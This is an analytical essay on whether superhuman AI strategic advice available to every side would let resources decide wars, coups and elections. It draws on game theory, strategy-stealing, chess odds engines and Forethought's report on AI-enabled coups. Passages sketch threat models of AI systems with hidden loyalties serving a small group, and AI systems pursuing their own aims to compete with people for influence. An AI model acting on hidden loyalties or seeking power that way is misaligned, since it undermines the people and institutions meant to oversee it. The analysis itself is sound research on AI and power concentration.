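# Whether resources decide power struggles when every side plays near-optimally

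## The claim and its terms

A power struggle is a contest over who governs. Examples include wars, coups, uprisings and elections, as well as slower contests, as when a head of government tries to strip a court of its powers and the opposition resists. People usually explain the outcomes by each side's resources, how well it planned, and luck. Advanced AI may change how much each of these matters. If every side could consult a strategist better than any human general or campaign manager, the sides would no longer differ in how well they planned. Some people conclude that arms, money, public standing and office would then decide the outcome.

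The argument has four steps:

1. The outcome of a power struggle depends on the sides' resources, their skill, and chance.
2. Superhuman strategic advice, once every side has it, removes the differences in skill.
3. Resources therefore decide the outcome.
4. Incumbents and the already strong therefore gain.

The force of the argument comes from the fact that skill is one of the few things a weaker side can have more of. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds between two sides follow a simple rule:

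odds of A against B = (resources of A ÷ resources of B) × (skill of A ÷ skill of B)

A government with 7 units of resources faces a movement with 3. If the movement plans 7/3 times as well as the government, its skill offsets its smaller resources and the fight is even. If both sides then get the same adviser, the skill ratio becomes 1 and the odds become 7 to 3 for the government, even though neither side's resources have changed.

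Steps 3 and 4 are less rigorous than they look. Removing skill from the list of three causes should leave two, but step 3 also drops chance without explanation. Step 4 treats incumbents and the strong as one group, but an incumbent is the faction that holds office now, whether or not it is the strongest. For example, a president whose generals have deserted him is a weak incumbent.

### What factions hold

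A faction is a group that acts as one side in a struggle over who governs, such as a party, a junta, an insurgent army, or the leadership of a company with political ambitions. Its structural resources are what it holds before the struggle starts. They come in four kinds, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to take over a state, contains an example of each.

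Armed force is the most obvious resource, and a faction may not need much of it. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Money works less directly. Governments funded by natural resources rather than taxes tend to become less accountable, a pattern known as the resource curse. A ruler with oil revenue, for example, can keep paying the police when citizens refuse to pay taxes.

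Legitimacy is the belief, among those whose obedience matters, that a faction has the right to rule. Forethought argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If a colonel announces a takeover in such a country, the brigade formally under the colonel's command may not obey.

Position means the advantages that come from holding office, controlling procedure, or having a particular place in a chain of command or network. For example, the head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, so their orders go through an existing chain of command and look lawful to the soldiers who receive them. A challenger with just as many sympathisers in the barracks first has to set up a way to give them orders.

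The definition counts only what a faction holds at the start of the struggle. Force and legitimacy may not stay fixed until then, especially if AI-controlled forces replace soldiers.

### Near-optimal play

Near-optimal play is planning so good that no available change of plan would improve a side's prospects by much. Game theory makes the idea exact. Hold the rivals' plans fixed, and let U(s) be a side's chance of winning with plan s. The plan s is near-optimal if, for every other available plan t,

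U(t) − U(s) ≤ ε

where ε is some small number. With ε at 0.01, no switch of plan would add more than one percentage point to the side's chance of winning.

Under this definition, a side can play near-optimally and still lose. A chess player with only a king against a king and queen can find the best move every time and still lose to a competent opponent. The value of a game is the result each side can expect when all play optimally, given the rules and the starting position. That value is a loss for the player with the bare king in nearly every position, and a draw in noughts and crosses. Good play secures only the value of the position unless the opponent makes a mistake, and an opponent with an equally good adviser makes few. A weak faction's best plan may therefore be to settle early or not to start a power struggle.

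The definition also depends on the word "available", which assumes that someone could, in principle, list the plans and compare them. The rules of chess determine which plans are on that list, but a struggle over a government has no such rules. One reply to the argument starts from this difference.

### Two senses of "decisive"

Suppose that both sides plan near-optimally and that the government, with its better troops and fuller treasury, would win 70 times in 100. Its resources are decisive on average because they determine each side's odds. Where the sides can divide the prize, as with seats or ministries, resources may instead determine each side's expected share. They are not decisive in the single case, because the government could still lose this particular struggle. If it fought ten separate struggles at the same odds, it would have less than a 3% chance of winning all ten.

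If "decide" in step 3 means "fix the odds", the step follows fairly easily from the first two. If it means "fix the winner", the argument needs a further premise, that excellent planning removes chance as well as differences in skill. Chess resembles this second case, since a given position under perfect play always yields the same result. In backgammon, perfect players still roll dice, so the position fixes only the odds.

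Whether the claim is about single cases or averages also changes what would count as evidence. One victory by a weaker side that planned as well as its opponent would refute the claim about single cases. It would be slight evidence against the claim about averages, which only a long run of struggles could test. The average may matter little to the people involved, though, because the winner of a struggle over a state usually takes the army and the treasury, so the loser can't try again with the same resources.

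### Where the question comes from

The discussion began with the worry that only one side, rather than every side, would have AI advice. In April 2025, the research organisation Forethought published a report identifying three ways advanced AI could make coups more likely. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

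Forethought expects exclusive access to arise in two stages. First, the number of leading AI projects shrinks because training costs rise, a project that automates its own research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Then access narrows within the remaining projects. Staff lose access to the most dangerous capabilities while chief executives and senior officials demand it, and once AI systems do the research, few human researchers need access. A leader with exclusive access could use the systems to win elections by strong majorities, form alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on power, while keeping each step deniable.

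Forethought's proposed remedy varies with the capability. It would keep military capabilities narrow and overseen by several government bodies, and would give cyber capabilities first to those who defend critical systems. It would typically share strategic ability widely. Where public release would be too disruptive, it would still give access to company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments. It reasons that if everyone had such capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, since "different actors could keep each other in check".

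That claim is about small groups and leaves open which large groups would gain an advantage once they all have equally good advice. A remedy that blocks a conspiracy of twelve people might still entrench a ruling party of a million. RAND's *AI as Strategist* sketches the international version, in which AI agents seek relative advantage for rival governments.

The closest published argument to the four-step argument is about citizens rather than coup plotters. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) asked whether giving everyone a personal AI representative would prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work of institutions. He thinks it would help only marginally, because states and corporations would have representatives too and could pay for stronger ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large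 company because the company also relies on human brains, but a person's cheap model would probably lose to the company's most expensive one. Even if the representatives were equally good, a corporation's many copies would coordinate more easily than those of millions of citizens with different aims.

Most of this attacks step 2 by denying that advice would be equal. A reader commenting on Kulveit's essay accepts that premise and reaches the same conclusion. The commenter argues that even if only individual humans had advisers, and every adviser were capped at the same intelligence, the richest could still follow strategies that require starting capital, and their influence would grow fastest. This is step 3 with money as the resource. The argument is a conjecture, and Kulveit himself says that the field lacks a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the equilibria that the parties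 can reach.

### Is access becoming more equal?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and offered it only to selected institutions and companies. Tanabe's *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026) suggests that this may be the start of a two-tier system of provision. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes restricting releases on security grounds as a growing industry pattern. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies.

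In the essay *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht makes the fullest case for expecting scarcity. Developers hold models back because they fear misuse and because rivals can train cheaper imitations on the models' outputs. Computing power is short, so each new customer for a frontier model costs the developer a good deal, unlike in ordinary software. Once the US government controls access to the models, it may also use that access as a bargaining chip. Leicht expects the security agencies to get each new model first, then trusted American firms, then everyone else some months later. Falling prices do not remove this queue, because they make last year's model cheap while the newest one stays expensive.

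Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, work against the concentration of AI power. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary ones. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter supporting open weights. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* nonetheless expects two tiers, in which AI is used everywhere but only a few own the strongest systems.

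The latest reports favour that reading. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy, though adopted for safety, would produce the exclusive access that Forethought feared.

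So the AI available to everyone is improving, but the gap between it and the best AI may be growing too. Equal access would not guarantee equal use, either. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes Americans for whom AI is a revolution and others for whom it is a smarter search bar. How much any of this weakens step 2 depends on whether there is a limit to how good strategic planning can get. If there is, a model some months behind the frontier might already plan near-optimally, and the leader's extra intelligence would add little. If there isn't, a lead in AI is itself an unusually valuable resource. The disputes of 2026 were mostly about cyber capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about access to strategic advice.

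### The two replies

According to two replies, resources would not decide the outcome even if every side had equally good advice. The first reply is based on residual uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains after the best possible planning. The second is based on open-endedness, which means that no one can list all the moves, issues and players a struggle may come to include, so "optimal" would have no clear meaning. The original claim and the two replies differ on how much chance good planning can remove and whether politics resembles a game with a fixed set of moves. They also differ on whether the strongest of several factions benefits from its strength or provokes the others to unite against it, whether force and legitimacy are settled before the struggle begins, and who gains when rivals can bargain instead of fighting.

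## The case that resources decide between equally skilled sides

The case that resources decide between equally skilled sides has three parts. Game theory shows what still separates two sides when both play perfectly. A theorem about coalitions, and the idea of strategy-stealing that grew out of it, extend the point to groups of unequal size. A debate about money in an economy run by AI bears on whether a poor faction could ever catch up.

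### What perfect play leaves over

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo published a short paper on the theory of chess. Textbooks credit him with proving that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. Crooked Timber's *Trembling hands* (2004) quotes that version from a course book and adds that Zermelo proved something much narrower. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) compares the modern statements with the original and finds that most match it only in part. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* explains that Zermelo dealt with two-person games without chance, in which the players have strictly opposed interests and only finitely many positions can arise. He asked when a player can force a win from a given position.

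The textbook version is true regardless of who first proved it, and the proof is short. If the rules end every game within some limited number of moves, we can mark each final position as a White win, a Black win or a draw. We then go back one move. If it is White's turn, we mark the position as a White win if at least one move leads to a White win, as a draw if no move wins but at least one draws, and as a Black win otherwise. We do the same for Black and keep working backwards until we have marked the starting position. That mark is the value of the game, and it doesn't depend on the players' skill. Chess has far too many positions for any computer to finish this procedure, but its starting position still has a value.

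Generals and party leaders often have to choose without seeing the other side's choice, as chess players never do. von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the corresponding result for games of that kind. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it for two players who each have a finite list of strategies and whose gains and losses cancel out. Let a(i, j) be the first player's gain when the first player uses strategy i and the second uses strategy j. Let the players choose at random, with probabilities p and q, and write E(p, q) for the first player's average gain. Then

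max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does, and the right side is the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. Because the two are equal, neither player can expect to do better than v against an opponent who plays well.

An invented example shows where v comes from. A government can send its one mobile brigade to the capital or the port, and rebels will attack one of the two. The table gives the government's chance of surviving.

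| | Rebels attack the capital | Rebels attack the port |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade at the capital | 90% | 60% |
| Brigade at the port | 20% | 90% |

If the government always guards the capital, the rebels will attack the port, and the government survives 60% of the time. It does better by sending the brigade to the capital with probability 0.7 and to the port with probability 0.3, which gives it a 69% chance wherever the rebels strike. The rebels can hold it to 69% by attacking the capital with probability 0.3. Now suppose the government can pay for a small permanent garrison at the port, which raises the 60% in the table to 80%. The government's chance of survival when both sides play optimally then rises to about 81%. Without the garrison, no change in strategy could have gained those twelve points against rebels who play optimally.

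This is the firmest support for step 3 of the argument. In a two-sided game of pure conflict, once both sides play optimally, only the rules and the starting position are left to explain the result. One limit is that in games of von Neumann's kind the value fixes only an average, and the government with its new garrison still falls about 19 times in 100. Another is that a player's resources are only part of the starting position, and the rules determine how much they count. One extra seat can win the whole government under a simple majority vote, but a small advantage in chess usually wins nothing, because a lead has to reach a certain size before good play can turn it into a win. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has its scores scaled using games it plays against itself. A score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, while a level position means an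 almost certain draw.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened up games between unequal players by having the stronger one start without a piece. These odds games make it possible to vary skill and resources separately. The strongest recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program whose developers run special versions for odds play.

On 29 November 2025, strong club players and masters in Jerusalem played the chess program Leela Chess Zero at classical speed, with 90 minutes each and 30 seconds more per move. The program started 31 of the games without a rook, and of these it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). It did so while running on one home computer, playing up to a dozen games at once and moving at blitz speed. The developers estimate that the program is an even match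 for an International Master rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The players who beat it were nearly flawless, all with accuracy scores of at least 97%, while some players with scores of 90 to 92% lost.

At faster speeds the program can give up more material and still win. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost one match by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. In March 2026 the developers offered a prize to the first titled player to win more games than they lost against a version that gave up its queen for a knight. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes each with one extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's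 *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who finished ahead, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won by 20 to 14.

These results show how much of a handicap a large gap in skill can offset. If the argument about equal advice is right, the missing piece should matter more as the gap closes. Longer games partly test this, because extra thinking time improves the human's moves without changing the handicap. At rook odds, the program's results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The difference is nearly 600 points, and 400 points mean roughly ten to one in expected score. The developers say that slower play usually accounts for about 500 points, so odds play seems to widen the difference a little. The comparison is rough, since the opponents differed and many in Jerusalem were teenagers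 whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Grandmaster Liang, playing with an extra knight, also did better with more time. He lost six and drew four of ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the other four. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concludes that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive.

The program wins by exploiting its opponent's mistakes, so an equally skilled opponent would not let it win. Its developers tune it for opponents who make mistakes, and its search favors positions so complicated that a human will eventually overlook something. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) describes an early version whose search assumed an opponent of strength 2800 against its own 3300. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes a later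 version trained on games against an engine that imitates strong human play. That version beat a grandmaster at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how much the expectation of mistakes matters by having the program give up its queen against a fixed opponent and comparing two ways of searching. The standard search keeps improving the opponent's replies as it looks deeper, so it eventually assumes the best defence. Joshi's search stops improving those replies after a set number of visits, then samples from the imperfect mix of replies it has reached.

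| Positions searched per move | Games won, improving the opponent's replies | Games won, keeping them imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, thinking deeper eventually hurts a player who is a queen down. A player who assumes perfect replies sees that every line loses and has no reason to choose the one most likely to confuse a human. Joshi's version does better because it plays for errors the opponent will really make. If the opponent had an equally strong engine, most of those errors would disappear, and there would be no reason to play for them. An extra knight or rook would then almost certainly be enough to win. This is an inference from engine evaluations and from how the odds bots work, since none of these results comes from a match between equals at such odds. It is a safe inference, because the developers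 themselves call the starting position of a queen-for-knight game "resignable".

A weak faction in politics often relies on its opponent's mistakes. A small insurgent army may keep fighting for years because it expects the government to overreact, split, or tire. A government with good advice would avoid these mistakes.

### Copying the smaller side

Chess is a contest between two individuals, while factions are made up of many people and differ in size. The AI-safety researcher Jessica Taylor proved a theorem that covers such groups. In her model, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. She calls this a unit-sum game because the shares are never negative and add up to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that no player knows when choosing. The game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, meaning that when two players swap actions, they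 also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who follow a joint policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each member, possibly at random.

Her Theorem 2 covers coalitions that contain at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If such a coalition knows the other players' policies, it has a policy that secures at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

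The proof can be illustrated with 100 players, 80 in one coalition and 20 in the other, so that k is 5. Suppose the 20 plan to toss a coin and all go north if it lands heads and south if it lands tails. The 80 divide into four groups of 20, and each group tosses its own coin and follows the same plan. Because the players are interchangeable, all five groups have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects one fifth. On average, the rivals therefore get 20% and the coalition of 80 gets 80%.

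The coin toss could be replaced by any plan. However good the 20's plan is, the 80 can run four copies of it, while the 20 have too few members to copy a plan that needs 80. Another of Taylor's theorems shows how badly the smaller side can do. In a game with 100 players and 100 possible actions, everyone who picks the most popular action shares the prize. If a coalition of 51 players picks an action at random and all its members choose it, that action will be the most popular. An outsider has one chance in a hundred of guessing it, so the other 49 players together expect less than 1% of the prize.

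Theorem 2 provides no such bonus. It guarantees the larger side at most its proportional share, and often less, because k must be a whole number. For example, a coalition of 60 out of 100 reaches only k = 2, which guarantees it half. In some symmetric games, even a majority of nearly two-thirds can't secure more than half.

We can apply the theorem to a power struggle by treating each player as an equal unit of resources, such as a soldier or a dollar. A faction with 80% of the units can then expect 80% of the prize or, if the prize is indivisible, an 80% chance of winning it. Resources would be decisive on average, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a strong faction's lead would grow.

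The whole proof depends on symmetry, which requires a soldier to be worth as much to one side as to the other, even though the government's soldiers may be in the ministries and the rebels' in the hills. Taylor saw that the right way for a group to gain resources depends on its position. She therefore suggested interpreting an "action" as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, but admitted that it isn't obvious how anyone could copy that from a rival.

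The large coalition must also know the rival's policy, though not how the coin will land. Taylor pointed out that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But her proof doesn't require the 80 to be better organised than the 20. Each of the four groups of 20 within the 80 needs only as much joint planning as the rivals already have, and the groups don't need to coordinate with each other.

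### How far strategy-stealing holds outside the model

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned the proof into a claim about the real world in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), where "stealing" means copying. He considered AI systems that pursue their own aims and compete with people for influence over the long-run future. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can use later, once they know what they want.

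The same assumption also applies to rival human factions. If it holds, a challenger can't gain on a government by being clever, because the government can use an equally clever strategy with every unit of its larger resources. Christiano considers the assumption a good approximation, not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it can fail.

Copying a rival's strategy can fail for practical reasons. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes a hedge fund that starts with 90% of the wealth and should be able to keep at least 90% by copying its competitors. The paper gives two reasons why it might not: the competitors may hide what they are doing, or the fund may be unable to do the same thing. Equally good advice helps more with the first problem than the second. In a two-sided contest, von Neumann's theorem guarantees each side a plan that works without knowledge of the other's, so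 a faction with a near-optimal adviser has less need to spy. But an army of 100,000 can't hide in a few villages the way a band of 100 can, even if its adviser knows exactly how the band does it.

Four of the failures Christiano describes depend on what a faction wants or how well it stays united, and would apply even if every faction had equally good and obedient advisers.

Reckless threats can win a side more than its share of resources would suggest. Taylor's proof assumes a prize of fixed size, but *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that real conflicts lack this feature, because someone can threaten to destroy what is at stake. Suppose a faction with a fifth of the army controls the dam above the capital and cares little whether the city floods. The government may own four other dams, but its supporters live below them, so nobody would believe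 it if it threatened a flood. The faction may win concessions out of proportion to its size without fighting. A faction that minds catastrophe less can also take bigger gambles during the struggle.

Factions also differ in how easily they can persuade. Landowners can copy a peasant party's canvassing methods, slogans and choice of speakers, but not its promise to break up the great estates. With equally good speechwriters on both sides, the party whose aims appeal to more people would still gain more from each speech. How far this counts against the resource argument depends on when the appeal takes effect. If people already believe that the peasant party has the right to rule, that belief is legitimacy, which is one of the party's resources. But a count of what each side held beforehand would not include supporters who join during the campaign because they like the promise.

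Unity matters because the four groups in Taylor's proof all belong to one coalition. If they were four parties that agreed only on keeping the other 20 players out of office, each would expect a fifth of the prize, and none would be stronger than the rival it opposed. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* notes that simple goals also make coordination easier. Opponents who want only to remove a president may therefore act together more easily than a government whose ministers must agree on taxes, schools and a war.

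The last of the four concerns what a faction spends on other aims. Suppose a government with 70 units of resources faces a movement with 30. If the government spends half of its resources on the pensions, roads and hospitals its supporters expect, it brings 35 units to the struggle. If the movement spends nothing on other aims, it brings all 30, and the government's odds fall from 7:3 to 7:6. Christiano treated a similar difference, in how much people care about the distant future, as a one-time advantage for those who care more that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what they might have had. His point applies well here, because the loser of a struggle over a state may get no second chance.

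The resource argument can account for disunity and other spending if observers measure the force and money that a faction can commit, which may be much less than it owns. Threats and persuasion are harder to account for. A defender could count recklessness and an appealing programme as resources too, but if everything that helps a side win counts as a resource, then "resources decide" is true by definition and can't be used to predict who will win.

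Wei Dai also objected that the people who take the advice make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and can't adopt a subtle strategy that they don't understand. An AI that defers to its users will inherit their errors. Christiano answered that users don't need to understand every move. A user could ask an AI to build up resources and keep them under the user's control, and leave the method to the AI. How well a faction plays therefore depends partly on how much its leaders are willing to delegate. A cautious cabinet that insists on understanding each step might play worse than a reckless one with the same adviser.

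### Why the rich might keep their lead

The argument so far treats each side's resources as fixed. A poor faction might hope to gain more by attracting talented people and building something its rich rivals failed to build. The writer L Rudolf L argues that AI would prevent this.

Rudolf starts by arguing that talent is hard to buy. People with money often can't tell who is talented. Those whom everyone recognises as outstanding are scarce and can't be copied. Many of them also care more about their work than about pay, like an artist with a vision or a founder who would make a poor employee. Rudolf's main example is the space industry. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX began. Blue Origin grew to about 11,000 employees, compared with 13,000 at SpaceX, but still fell far behind. Rudolf also cites the Wright brothers, who used the proceeds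 of a bicycle shop and beat the well-funded Samuel Langley.

SpaceX's success against Blue Origin may not be an example of a poor competitor beating a rich one. One reader replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, although more of its money came with obligations to investors and customers. If so, the example instead shows that a company can waste money.

AI that could replace human labour would remove each of the obstacles. Once one AI system had proved itself an outstanding researcher, its owner could copy it, and anyone could hire as many copies as they could pay to run. Competition between the copies would push the price down, and the systems would not hold out for a project they believed in. Money would then buy results far more reliably than it does now, and people without money would lose the main thing they could offer instead. Rudolf concludes that those who hold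 significant capital when such AI arrives would have a permanent advantage, and that upstarts would not defeat them. He doubts that politics would undo this, and cites historical research finding that large reductions in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate choice.

This fits the four-step argument closely. Talent is a form of skill, and a weaker side could often get more of it by recruiting people whom money couldn't attract. But if every faction can hire the same people, each one's share of the talent depends on how much it can pay.

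Money can also buy better advice from the same adviser, because it pays for more computation. In Joshi's experiment, searching deeper improved his version of the program but eventually made the standard one worse, so extra computation helps only when the method can use it. Unless more computation soon stops improving plans, the richer side would have better plans as well as more resources. That would undermine step 2 of the argument but make its conclusion more likely.

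Rudolf is less sure about politics. He thinks it might be among the fields that AI affects least, because most people want a human to do the job and because politicians write the rules about what AI may do. He finds it hard to say whether incumbents would gain. AI might help challengers who can't raise much money by making campaigning cheaper, but it would help well-funded candidates if expensive AI were much better than cheap AI. He expects both effects to be smaller than AI's effect on how ideas spread. He is just as undecided about coups. An automated army would need fewer people's cooperation to act, but its owners could also write limits on its use into the software.

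His doubts matter here because his best evidence comes from business. A rich company can hire engineers, and cloned engineers would do the same work, but if a party buys ten thousand cloned canvassers, voters might turn them all away.

### Upstarts and new elites

Readers of Rudolf's essay objected that large companies already have far more capital and many more clever people than new companies do, but don't reliably win. One reader asked why AI should change that and gave Google as a test case. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, designed its own chips, ran its own data centres, and had more cash and more ways of reaching customers than any start-up. Yet in the reader's judgement it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

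Google is a better test than Blue Origin because it had already bought the talent. If something else held it back, such as slow decisions or the fear of damaging a profitable business, a million cloned researchers might not have helped. This counts against Rudolf's claim that the shortage of talent is what protects upstarts. It counts less against the claim about near-optimal play, because deciding too slowly and guarding the wrong business are planning errors, and a company that planned near-optimally would by definition make few of them. It remains unclear whether a large organisation, even with a better adviser, can act on good advice when some of its own managers would lose by it.

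Other readers argued from history that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of America's Gilded Age all thought their position was permanent, and that new technology helped bring each of them down. A more detailed version of the objection starts from scarcity. When AI makes labour cheap, whatever is still scarce becomes valuable, perhaps chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals, and its owners become powerful. On this view, "capital" is too broad a term to be useful, since it covers both a rare earth refinery and an ice cream van. Owners of capital would also turn against each other, because Walmart and most of Amazon's business depend on ordinary customers with money to spend, while a company that sells mainly to other AI companies does not.

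Rudolf replied that chip factories and power stations are capital. He is right, and this defends the claim that resources decide, but it does little to show that today's rich would stay on top. A family that owns shopping centres and a company that owns power stations may start with equal wealth and end up with very different amounts of power. The rich could try to avoid this by moving their money early into whatever will be scarce, and near-optimal advice would help them choose. But if every investor had the same advice, the price of power stations would rise before most of them could buy. The gain would go to those who already owned the right assets, and the people who became powerful this way might not be the ones who held power before.

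Money has a further weakness in a struggle over who governs. A bank balance or share certificate gives its owner power only while courts and police enforce the claim, and the winner will control both. A faction that relies mainly on money therefore has reason to spend it before the outcome is in doubt. Another reader made a related point about Rudolf's scenario, that the main question is whether rights over the different kinds of capital will stay stable.

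Another objection is that money matters partly because it buys better advisers. In court, a rich litigant can hire specialists and drag out a case with paperwork until the other side runs out of money. The reader who predicted a split among the owners of capital argued that AI would end this, because one competent person with a good model could match the output of a traditional legal team. The reader also argued that the rich get much of their power from exclusive access to the most expensive labour, which AI would replace first because replacing it is most profitable. Rudolf called this an important point and agreed that the effect was large and positive.

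The simple odds in the four-step argument assume that the weaker movement plans better than the government, so equal advice removes the movement's only advantage. The legal example assumes the reverse, that the side with more resources also has better advice. Suppose the government has 7 units of resources to the movement's 3, and its resources have also bought it advisers twice as good. Before both sides had equal advice, the odds would be 14 to 3 in the government's favour, and the movement would win about 18% of the time. Equal advice would change the odds to 7 to 3 and raise the movement's chance to 30%. The government would still be the favourite because of its resources, as in step 3 of the argument.

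## The case that chance still decides

The first reply to the four-step argument is that some chance remains even with perfect planning. If every side had equally good advice, the outcome would then depend on resources and luck, and a lead in resources would matter less when luck played a larger part.

### The paradox of skill

In 1941 Ted Williams batted above .400 for the season, which no major-league baseball player has done since. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin retold the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Gould found that night games and heavy travel did not explain the change. He also doubted that Williams was simply better than every later player, because athletes in sports measured against the clock have kept improving. He concluded that all the players had improved and that the differences between them had shrunk. Hedge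 Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin on The Paradox of Skill* (2013) reprints a sentence in which Gould wrote that great hitters had profited from weaknesses in other people's play and that better play removed them.

Mauboussin calls the general version the paradox of skill. Where results depend on both skill and luck, luck accounts for more of the differences in results as competitors improve and become more alike. If skill and luck are independent of each other, their variances add up:

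variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Suppose the variances of skill and luck are both 1, so that luck accounts for half of the variance in results. If the spread of skill then halves, its variance falls to a quarter, and luck accounts for 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in results. Mauboussin's *The Paradox of Skill* (Porchlight Books, 2012) describes a greater dependence on luck, which does not require the amount of luck to increase.

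The paradox arises only when competitors become closer in skill, so it would not appear if they all improved by the same amount. Equal AI advice would be the extreme case, because it would eliminate differences in skill. But the baseball example leaves out resources. In a struggle over a state, one side may start with twice as many troops. If the sides are equally skilled, luck and troops both account for more of the outcome.

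### A model with resources, skill and noise

A simple model shows how the two divide the result. Let the stronger side win if

R + S + N > 0

R is the stronger side's lead in resources. S is its lead in planning, which is negative when the weaker side plans better. N is noise, meaning everything that affects the result and that neither side's planning controls. Set R at 1, and let S and N vary from one struggle to the next along independent bell curves centred on zero. Their standard deviations, σS and σN, measure how widely they vary, since about two-thirds of the values on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the centre. The stronger side's chance of winning is then

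Φ(1 ÷ √(σS² + σN²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Equal advice sets σS to zero. The table compares that case with one in which σS is 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stronger side wins, skill unequal | Stronger side wins, skill equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 98% |
| 1 | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 62% | 63% |

When skill is equal and there is no noise, the side with more resources always wins, as in chess when one player has a decisive material advantage. With noise at 1, equal skill lowers the weaker side's chance of winning from 24% to 16%. All of its remaining wins come from luck, whereas some came from better planning before skill was equal. With noise at 3, luck outweighs the entire resource lead in about three out of four struggles, whichever side it favors. Equal skill then adds only about one percentage point to the stronger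 side's chance of winning.

Equal skill therefore helps the stronger side, but noise limits how much. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the noise in struggles over governments. The model also assumes that neither side plans better on average. If the weaker side usually plans better, as in the original argument, equal advice hurts its chances more than the table shows.

### What planning cannot remove

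Mauboussin defines luck as whatever lies outside a person's or organisation's control and could reasonably have gone differently. Better planning could reduce some of what people now call luck, since much of it is ignorance. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness of the event itself. Power struggles involve both kinds, and rivals can add to each.

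Good strategists sometimes create chance on purpose. Suppose a city has three gates, the defender can guard two, and the attacker will storm one. The attack succeeds if that gate is unguarded and fails otherwise. The defender does best by choosing at random which gate to leave unguarded, with equal odds for each. The attacker then has a one in three chance of getting in, whichever gate it storms. The attacker can guarantee itself the same chance by choosing its gate at random, also with equal odds. So even when both sides play optimally, chance decides whether a given attack succeeds.

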